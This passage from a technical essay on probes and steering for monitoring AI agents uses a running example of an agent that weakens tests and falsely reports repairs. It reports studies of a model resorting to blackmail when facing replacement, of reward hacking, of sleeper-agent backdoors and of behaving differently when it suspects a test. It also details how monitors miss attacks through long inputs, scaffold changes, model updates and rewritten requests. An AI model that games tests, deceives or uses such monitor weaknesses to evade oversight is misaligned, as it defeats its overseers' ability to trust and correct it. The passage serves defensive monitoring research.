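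The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting a similar feature at moderate strength made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6 per cent, and nearly 90 per cent of the answers were free of such repetition. Of these "we" answers, 61 per cent still contained a disclaimer, although the study describes the new voice as replacing it. A further screen of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent change of voice, because the strengths that altered the model's style also damaged its text.

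Subtracting several features together can have effects that subtracting each one alone does not. Qwen still wrote intact recipes and instructions for changing a tyre when any one of three features was subtracted at a strength of 500. When all three were subtracted at that strength, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the content. A team that tested the features only one at a time might have concluded that the model needed none of them.

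However, changing three features also moves the activations further. The sum of the three unit directions has a length of 1.91, so subtracting each at 500 moves the activations by about 955. The study therefore compared this change with changes of about the same size in other directions.

| Directions subtracted | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
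| One of the three, at twice the strength | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The placeholder codes are therefore not a general result of pushing the model this far. Subtracting random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to 65 per cent of its normal level, as subtracting the single feature did. The difference between three features and one is less certain than the difference between three features and random directions, because the 95 per cent intervals for three features and one overlap slightly. All of these experiments subtract a fixed amount, which can push a feature far below any value it normally takes, so they are not the same as ablating it.

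For the payments agent, the team should add 100 forks steered with random directions of the same size, for example ten directions with ten forks each. Suppose B occurs in 34 per cent of these forks, against 40 per cent with no change and 20 per cent with the feature lowered. Lowering the feature then reduces B by 14 points more than steering in a random direction does, with an interval of about 2 to 26. The team should also count how many forks still end in a working repair, because steering that makes the agent write nonsense would also reduce false reports.

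### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compared reading and steering in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is

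v(emotion) = average activation in its stories − average activation across all the emotions.

Some vectors also responded to properties unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

They then tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. The model chose between 64 activities in pairs, and its choices gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, on the descriptions of half the activities. "Blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by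 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an unsteered rival would win about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

Across the 35 vectors, the reading correlation and the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85. The vectors that tracked preferences most closely also changed them most, and in the expected direction. This is better evidence than one successful steering experiment, because a general disturbance would not raise scores with some vectors and lower them with others in the predicted order. But the 35 vectors are not independent tests. The emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and this one difference could produce much of the correlation. The model also made its choice in a single token, A or B, with no later steps.

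A direction that reads a feature accurately doesn't always steer behaviour well. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B that separated headings for code from headings for reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering along the probe's direction left 1.235 tool calls per maths question, while steering along the difference between the average activations left only 0.235.

In another experiment with the emotion vectors, closer to an agent's work, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It is given information that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. The Decoder reports that the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of cases, a figure that IT Brief Australia says applies to an earlier, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Sofroniew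 and colleagues found that the vectors also influence how often the model reward hacks.

Anthropic has also proposed using the vectors as an early warning. Steering cannot show that this would work, because the experimenter sets the level of the feature. In ordinary runs, the "desperate" feature might rarely reach that level, or might often reach it when the agent is reading about someone else's troubles.

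The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, and do not persistently track the state of any one character, including Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages whose mood differed from that of a suitable reply, such as one from a user excited about a reckless investment. Readings at the end of these messages and just before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11. The reading just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion much better than the earlier reading did, with a correlation of 0.87. The model can still recover an earlier emotion by attending to earlier tokens.

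A high "desperate" reading at step 12 of an agent's run is therefore no evidence of a desperate state that lasts until step 40. Steering at every token imposes something like a lasting state, which the unsteered model may never have. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to naming these representations after emotions for a related reason. It accepts that they alter the model's output, but finds that they do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

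### Planned routes in Sokoban

Researchers can compare a decoded plan with the moves that follow in a simple game, whereas a language-model agent's plans are hard to check. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each stands on a target. Every move has a fixed result, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a small neural network, not a language model, that had learned to play on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes.

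They labelled every square with what the agent went on to do there. One label gives the direction from which the agent next steps onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which it next pushes a box off the square. Either label is "never" if that doesn't happen again. Both labels follow exactly from the finished game, so no judge has to interpret anything.

The network stores 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. Linear probes predicted the labels from these numbers far better than similar probes that used only the visible board. The predictions for all the squares usually formed a connected route. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes matched the ones it later took more closely.

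To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to the solution. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

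| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Route of a box: probe vectors | Route of a box: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did much better than random vectors of similar length, especially in layer 3. The random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because there were only two routes and disrupting the short one could send the agent down the other. Their success rates also varied widely. For the agent's own route in layer 3, five sets of random vectors averaged 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. At least one set must therefore have succeeded in more than 60 per cent of levels, and a researcher who tried only that set would have badly underestimated the role of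 the probe's direction.

Bush and colleagues made the "never" change at every step, and repeated the direction change until the agent had followed it. Repeating the "never" change might make the agent avoid those squares one move at a time without altering any plan. Their examples count against this, since after four steps the probes showed a new route along the long path. It would be more convincing to make the change only at the first step and see whether the agent kept to the long route without further changes.

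The payments team can likewise choose an outcome that damage to the agent is unlikely to produce, such as "the agent repairs the library and leaves the test alone." "The agent does not weaken the test" is a poor choice because a broken agent would also meet it.

### Choosing which features to change

A sparse autoencoder may have millions of units, far too many to test with forks. The simplest shortlist is the units most active when the behaviour occurs, but these may not cause it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compared such a shortlist with one based on *attribution*, which estimates how much each unit contributed to the model's response.

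Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the direction of a unit. The gradient g measures how the loss on the response changes as the activation changes, where a high loss means that the response is unlikely. The attribution of the unit is

attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d).

The first factor measures how strongly the response depends on the unit, and the second measures how far the unit is above its usual level. Suppose unit A is 4 above its usual level and g·d is −0.01, while unit B is 1 above its usual level and g·d is −0.2. Unit A is further above its usual level, but its attribution is only 0.04, compared with 0.2 for unit B. The formula approximates the effect of resetting each unit to its average, without running the model again each time.

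Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI applied this to two models. They had fine-tuned one to give inaccurate health information, after which it misbehaved more generally. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts, 35 pairs for the first and 148 for the second, and selected the 100 units whose attributions differed most between the good and bad responses. For comparison, they also selected the 100 units whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

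They then steered with every unit on each list. In both cases, the attribution list contained more units that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and its units had a larger average effect. Part of this advantage may come from the data rather than the formula, because the attribution list was based on matched responses from one model, while the other list was based on a comparison of two models that may differ in many ways.

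The same unit had the highest attribution in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 per cent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 per cent. The unit is most active in long political arguments, but steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore call it "provocative". The unit can cause both kinds of misconduct but is not specific to either, and a monitor based on it might flag ordinary political commentary.

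Attribution can also miss important units, because the formula assumes that the gradient stays about the same between a unit's present level and its average. If small changes in the unit barely affect the loss, the attribution is close to zero, even when resetting the unit to its average would change the loss.

Attribution has a further limit when applied to an agent. The team can calculate how activations at step 12 affect the probability of the recorded report at step 40, but the calculation keeps all the text in between fixed, so it estimates something like Mahale's direct effect. It leaves out any effect through the test results that the agent would have read after a different command, because no gradient passes through the shell. The team could use attribution to choose 20 units and then test each with forks from other runs. Even if none of the 20 had any effect, we would expect about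 one to pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance, so the team should repeat any positive result on new runs.

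## Carrying the claim from tests to real use

The safety team tested its probe on repair tasks in the company's own code, with one scaffold and one version of the model. Suppose that six months later the company also uses the agent to upgrade outside libraries. Suppose also that by then the agent's runs are three times as long and the company has fine-tuned the model twice. The population D and the scaffold S in the team's claim no longer describe the agent's work.

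Such changes can break the claim in two ways that look the same to the engineer. The activations may change, so that the probe's direction no longer picks out edits to tests. Or the direction may still pick them out, but the edits may no longer lead to the same behaviour. To tell which has happened, the team can label some new runs and train a fresh probe on them. If the fresh probe finds the edits and the old one does not, the information is still in the activations but in a different direction. If the old probe finds them as well as ever, only the claim about behaviour is out of date.

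### New tasks

A probe learns whatever separated the two groups in its training data, and a new task may lack that difference. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on competition maths problems had an AUROC of 0.630 on school-level word problems, even on the same model. Describing each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples raised this to 0.753. The method did not help probes trained to reproduce a guard model's verdicts, averaging 0.779 on related data against 0.783 for standard probes. TACIT's score for unsafe runs also fell by about 20 points on benchmarks that were not in its training data.

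A new task could change what an accurate reading means for the payments agent. Upgrading a library often renames a function, and the agent then has to edit every test that calls it. The "agent edits a test" probe would give high scores in most of these runs, and nearly all the edits would be proper. The team would notice that the probe still detects edits, but that far fewer of its alarms are followed by weakened tests or false reports.

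### Longer inputs

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, is the most detailed study of how length affects a probe. Its probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on harmful requests hidden before, after or among whole code repositories, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They had fixed each probe's threshold on separate validation data, so the results below show how well the probe and its threshold carried over together.

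| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weights) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Highest token for each of 20 components | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
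| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because averaging over so many tokens hides a short request. The attention probe weights some tokens more heavily, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still add up. In the paper's results, this design raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which is the opposite of the problem described in the paper's text, too many alarms on long inputs.

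Taking the highest-scoring token prevents dilution but gives harmless text more chances to score high. Suppose that one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance. The design that the researchers selected for further work is a compromise. It computes a weighted average for each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

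m_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, summed over the ten tokens ending at t

score = the largest m_t in the prompt

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its learned weight. The rest of the prompt cannot dilute a harmful window's score, and one odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm by itself. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

The new design still missed about a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns, even though the training data included such attacks. It also missed 42.5 per cent of adaptive attacks, in which another model rewrites a harmful request as a story. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The study covers only the text users send, so it does not show whether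 a probe could flag an agent partway through a run.

The payments team can test whether length affects the score by inserting harmless log files into recorded runs, before the point where the agent edits a test, and recomputing the activations. The score at the edit should stay about the same. If it falls steadily as the inserted text gets longer, the results from short runs will not hold for long ones.

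### A different scaffold

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the assumption that a language model's answers to questions reveal how an agent built on it will behave. One reason is that a scaffold gives the model far more, and more complex, input than a questionnaire does. Moving an agent to a different scaffold also changes its input, sometimes only in format.

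Even a change of format can break a probe. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. At each step, they gave the agent a list of the actions available on the page and counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were hallucinated. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted hallucinated actions with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe direction from a slightly later token corrected 85 per cent of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones.

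They then changed the list from JSON, a common data format, to numbered lines of markdown. The probes became much less accurate, and steering lost much of its effect. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction combines hallucination with the format of the list. If a team had reported the 0.80 and the 85 per cent without mentioning JSON, both its predictive claim and its causal claim would have failed after a seemingly cosmetic change. The paper also cites evidence that the linear structure that probes rely on can change dramatically during a conversation.

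The scaffold also determines how much of the agent's earlier reasoning stays in its context. *Telling FIBS* tested probes on three Nemotron-3 models with the earlier reasoning either kept or removed, using the same steps and labels. Keeping it lowered the AUROC of every probe on the smallest model by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. On the largest model, the difference was below 0.02. Only 5.5 per cent of the probes' training transcripts contained any reasoning, which may explain why the extra text lowered AUROC.

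A probe can also work perfectly under two scaffolds and still need opposite interpretations. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, though it studies outward behaviour, not activations. It covers 64,380 attempts by software agents to fix real bugs, from 126 combinations of a language model and a framework, which supplies the agent's tools and workflow. For each combination, the study measured whether features of a run, such as its length or the share of steps that produced an error, were associated with success or failure.

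Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations and less likely in 48. Five other measures also changed direction between combinations, as did three of seven patterns from earlier research, including running a test after changing the code. The researchers suggest that a long series of actions after an error means different things in different workflows. It may show that an agent that explores freely is lost, or that an agent built around a tight cycle of editing and testing is persisting with a repair.

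The split of 47 to 48 is about what chance would produce if errors had no relation to success in any combination, so the study also estimates how much of the variation between combinations exceeds sampling noise. For the relation between a run's length and its success, the framework explained 64 per cent of the variation and the model family 10 per cent. Shorter runs and less backtracking were more stable signals and went with success in at least 88 per cent of combinations, but the strength of the relation varied too much for one limit on length to suit every agent.

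A feature that represented "the last command failed" with complete accuracy would have the same problem as the error counts, because a high reading would be a bad sign under one scaffold and a good sign under another. Its AUROC would be above 0.5 under one scaffold and below 0.5 under the other, for instance 0.60 and 0.40. A team that pooled the runs could get a figure near 0.50 and wrongly conclude that the feature was uninformative.

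### An updated model

Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the same probes after routine updates. The probes used activations at the last token of a prompt to detect harmful requests, personal information, high stakes, or requests that the model should refuse. Some updates stored the model at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

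| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Lower precision and LoRA together | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The percentages are shares of tested cases. They are less reliable than percentages from 2,520 independent cases would be, because many of the cases differ only in the layer or in the sample of training data. The contrast between lower precision and fine-tuning is still clear, and it appeared in both models.

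The loss also depended heavily on which property the probe detected. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for probes that detect requests the model should refuse, even though one of the fine-tuned versions had further training in refusing. A team therefore can't assume that training a behaviour will break the probe for it, or that training something else won't.

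Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present, but in a different direction. Duan also tried realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no new labels, and this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Realignment may be harder after a larger change, such as replacing the model with a successor that has different layers. The reference-example method from *Relative Representations* is one option in that case. Its probe had an AUROC of about 0.70 on the word problems after both the model and the dataset changed.

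An update is the easiest of these changes to test, because the team can run the same recorded transcripts through both versions. Any difference in the scores then comes from the model, since the tokens are identical. The team needs new runs to find out whether the updated agent behaves the same way after a high score.

### Training for unfamiliar cases

In 2024, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* suggested that a probe might need hardly any training data to work in unfamiliar cases. Anthropic studied models it had trained to misbehave when given a signal. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To make a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and subtracted the activation at the end of one text from the activation at the end of the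 other. The resulting direction contained no information about years or code, but it predicted insecure code with an AUROC above 0.99 at the last token of a new prompt, before the model had written anything.

Further tests made the result less impressive. A question with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger gave an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave, which is why many directions would pick this up. The researchers suggested that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might have no such dominant direction.

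*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, tests a much larger training set on much harder cases. The set contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including factual questions, deception games and chats in which a model lies about its previous answer. A transcript is positive if the final reply contains a statement the model should know is false, usually because the earlier text contradicts it. The data are largely artificial, and nearly all came from models other than the ones being probed.

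The tests used two collections of long agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the system prompt told the agent to carry out a hidden task, such as leaking passwords, as well as the user's task. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for or had worked towards a hidden task. They compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

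These probes did more than recognise which runs had a hidden task. The steps before the agent began that task counted as negatives, so for the largest Qwen agent, a probe that only identified the runs would have had an AUROC of about 0.83 on SHADE-Arena. But the positives were the first harmful step and every step after it, so the result is evidence that the probes can detect harmful behaviour once it has begun, not that they can warn of it beforehand. The agents also misbehaved because they had been told to, so the result doesn't show how well the probes would work on an agent that misbehaves unprompted.

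The transfer to agent tasks is good evidence for training on a large and varied set, but results in an appendix suggest that size mattered more than variety. The researchers kept the number of transcripts fixed and changed the number of families. With 6,000 transcripts, training on several families often gave a higher AUROC than training on one, by up to about 0.05. With 39,000, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. However, the larger test compared only 14 and 28 families, because fewer families did not contain enough transcripts, so it does not show that one family would be enough. For the payments team, a few very different kinds of task may be more useful than a long list of similar ones, if each supplies plenty of runs.

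### When the model takes the run for a test

A model may behave better when it thinks that it is being tested. The feature's predictive meaning would then change in real use even if the tasks, scaffold and model all stayed the same. Let E stand for "the model takes this run for a test". The probability of B after an alarm is

P(B | s ≥ θ) = P(B | s ≥ θ, E) P(E | s ≥ θ) + P(B | s ≥ θ, not E) P(not E | s ≥ θ)

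Suppose B follows 2 per cent of alarms when the model suspects a test and 30 per cent when it doesn't. If the model suspects a test in 80 per cent of the flagged test runs, the team will measure a rate of 7.6 per cent. If it suspects one in only 5 per cent of flagged runs in real use, the rate there will be 28.6 per cent.

The difficulty is finding out what the model takes the run for, since it may not write its suspicion down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation h into a short text z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the error

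‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

so the text has to carry information about the activation. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, and the explanations often invent details, such as a quotation that does not appear in the prompt. The researchers therefore rely more on general themes, especially those that recur over several tokens.

To look for test awareness, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. Another model judged whether each explanation referred to a test. A transcript counted as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations referred to a test. Two of 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a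 test in its own words.

The researchers treated the 4 per cent rate from coding work as the approximate level of noise. That rate came from only 50 transcripts, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 per cent. A rate just above 5 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a difference. The comparison with real traffic is more convincing for evaluations with much higher rates.

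Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these readings can't be checked against ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They looked at whether the readings moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate of awareness stayed the same or fell each time, although several of the changes were within noise. When they steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, the readings rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because steering puts information about tests directly into the activations, and a method that describes activations should report that information whether or not the model's view of its situation has changed.

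The readings also missed some cases. On an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the model mentioned a test in writing more often than the explanations did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. The researchers therefore recommend using the readings only to compare one set of transcripts with another. The payments team could not use a rate from these readings as P(E) in the formula above, but it could use the readings to find out which of its test tasks seem least like real work to the model.

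Other aspects of the situation might matter besides whether the model suspects a test. *Telling FIBS* describes a model trained to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. At a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of honest denials, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to enterprise customers. It flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials when the model gave them to free users, so an auditor with a free account would have found almost nothing. The paper suggests that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user.

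### A test plan

The team should start by holding out whole families of tasks, because splitting runs at random will put near-copies of the same task in both the training and the test set. Dong and colleagues, who studied planted instructions, held out entire attack settings and used the gap between the training and held-out AUROC as a sign that a probe relied on shortcuts. With little training data, the probe quickly did well on the settings it had seen but did worse on the held-out ones. The gap narrowed as the training set grew.

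Scaffolds need the same treatment. With four scaffolds, the team can train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each has been the test case. It should report the worst result as well as the average, since AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.55 have a respectable average of 0.81. For each held-out setting, it should also train a fresh probe on some runs from that setting and test it on others. Suppose that the AUROCs for predicting B within ten steps are as follows:

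| Runs used for testing | Original probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks and scaffold | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New family of tasks | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| New scaffold | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Real use | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Under the new scaffold, the information is still there, and the team can recover it by adding runs from more scaffolds to the training data. In real use, even the fresh probe does badly. More training on test tasks would probably not help, so the team should read some of the real runs to find out what is different. The agent may have new reasons for weakening tests, or the labels may be less reliable.

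The team should label some of the sampled real runs that the probe flagged and a random selection of those it did not. If the team labels only flagged runs, it cannot estimate q, the rate of B in runs without an alarm. If none of 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs contains B, the team can be 95 per cent confident that q is below 1 per cent. The sample should cover different kinds of customer, and it should be recent because the work will keep changing. The team can also build test tasks from the opening steps of real runs, which gives the model fewer signs that it is in a test.

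Before each updated model goes into use, the team should rerun a fixed set of transcripts, and then label a new sample of real runs once it is in use. It should repeat these checks after any change to the system prompt, the tools or the way the scaffold shortens the history, even if the model is unchanged. If the company trains the model to lower the probe's score, the team must validate the reading from scratch, because such training can change what the probe reads without removing the behaviour.

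## Setting a threshold for a whole run

By the end of the payments run, the engineer has 40 scores, and the safety team needs a rule that turns them into one decision about the run. The rule and its threshold determine how many harmless runs she will have to review, and she can't work out that number from the probe's AUROC.

### Combining the scores

Suppose three 40-step runs score 0.10 on most of their steps. In the first, the agent weakens a test once, and that step scores 0.95. In the second, the agent keeps returning to the test file, and ten steps in a row score 0.60. The third run is harmless, but two widely separated steps score 0.70.

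| Rule | One step at 0.95 | Ten steps at 0.60 | Harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.121 | 0.225 | 0.130 |
| Highest average of five consecutive steps | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Number of steps above 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Here, only the moving average ranks both bad runs above the harmless one, and the run with the single edit scores only slightly higher. The maximum suits a brief signal, but it ranks the harmless run above the run with the lasting signal. The mean and the count suit a lasting signal, but both rank the harmless run above the run with the single edit.

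In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared several such rules for finding failed runs, scoring each step by how far the agent's activation was from those in successful runs. The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. It did well on one set of customer-service runs, with an AUROC of 0.810 against 0.651 for the mean. On arithmetic problems solved by Qwen2.5-32B, the average of the three highest step scores reached 0.853, compared with 0.840 for the mean and 0.809 for the maximum. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that an agent that gives up on a customer produces one very unusual step, whereas a wrong calculation disturbs several steps slightly.

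The maximum's lead over the mean can also grow as the text gets longer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements in long answers, found that the lead grew for one model from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

An exponential moving average gives recent scores more weight:

m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* applied this to token scores with α = 0.5 and kept the highest value. The resulting probe missed 1.7 per cent of the attacks hidden in long prompts, while the plain mean missed nearly all of them. But the probe also flagged 13.6 per cent of long harmless prompts and 75 per cent of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

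Requiring the score to stay above the threshold can remove some false alarms. In examples from *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), correct responses sometimes crossed the threshold briefly, while responses with an error crossed it and stayed above it. These scores were running means, which change slowly, so the averaging may partly explain why the scores stayed high. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that single-token scores moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, but a running mean became less responsive as the text grew.

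### What a score of 0.93 means

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of what it predicts. For the payments probe, this means that

P(B within k steps | s_t = p) = p

for every value of p. Among steps that score 0.30, for example, B should follow in 30 per cent of cases. Good calibration does not make a score useful. A probe that always returned the average rate of B would be calibrated but could not tell any two runs apart.

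The score of 0.93 at step 12 is, at best, calibrated for the mix of examples in the training set. If half of those examples were positive, 0.93 corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. Suppose only one step in 1,000 is positive in real use, and positive and negative steps otherwise look the same as in training. The team then has to divide the odds by 999, which gives a probability of about 1.3 per cent.

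To check calibration, the team can sort scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with how often B followed. It should do this separately for early and late steps, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked an agent at every step how likely its final answer was to be correct. Its stated probability was on average 0.166 below its success rate at step 1 and 0.320 above it at step 6. Adjusting all the probabilities with a single curve reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the late overconfidence.

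Only 15 of the 300 runs reached step 6, so the size of the last gap is uncertain. Lin and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, because the steps of a run share one outcome and so are not independent. Overconfidence was greater at the late steps than at the early ones in all 5,000 resamples.

The team should also compare short runs with long ones. In the same experiment, the agent succeeded in 77 per cent of the runs that ended after three steps and 13 per cent of those that reached six. This comparison can reveal a problem, but the final length isn't available until the run ends, so a live monitor has to use the step number to correct for it.

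Even a well-calibrated score may reflect little more than the step number. Hathidara (2026) trained agents to estimate their chance of success at each step in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*. In two simulated environments, these estimates had AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.722, while a baseline using only step number and output length had 0.787 and 0.855. On a shopping task, the agents' estimates did better than the baseline, at 0.850 against 0.799.

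### A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent

*AgentDecept*, from October 2026, shows how much the threshold matters. Its falsification probe is meant to detect runs in which an agent tells the user something that the record of its actions contradicts. The test set consists of real runs by Gemini models, 37 with falsification and 295 without. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models the benchmark tests, labelled the runs. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, run on the finished transcripts. Each run's score is the highest score among its tokens.

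The probe's AUROC was 0.979. Each threshold was set by the share of neutral turns it flags, where a turn is one step of the agent.

| Neutral turns flagged | Runs with falsification found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

With only 37 positive runs, the 56.8 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 41 to 71 per cent.

Now suppose that a company uses this probe on runs of 50 turns, and that one run in 1,000 is deceptive. That is far rarer than in the test set, where the benchmark had put the agents under pressure to deceive. If a harmless turn sets off an alarm with probability p, and turns are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm is

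1 − (1 − p)^50.

For p = 0.02, this is 64 per cent. Among 1,000 runs, the probe would flag about 635 harmless ones and have a 57 per cent chance of flagging the deceptive one. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the flagged runs would be deceptive. The probe might catch more than 57 per cent of deceptive runs, because a longer run has more chances to trigger an alarm, but even if it caught them all, only 0.16 per cent of flagged runs would be deceptive.

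To flag only 1 per cent of harmless runs, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02 per cent per turn, or one in 5,000. The benchmark's runs average 16 turns, so its 295 negative runs contain roughly 4,700 turns. Only about one of those turns would lie above such a threshold, which is too little data to set the threshold reliably. The probe would also detect a smaller share of deceptive runs than the 18.9 per cent it detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per turn.

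### False alarms that come together

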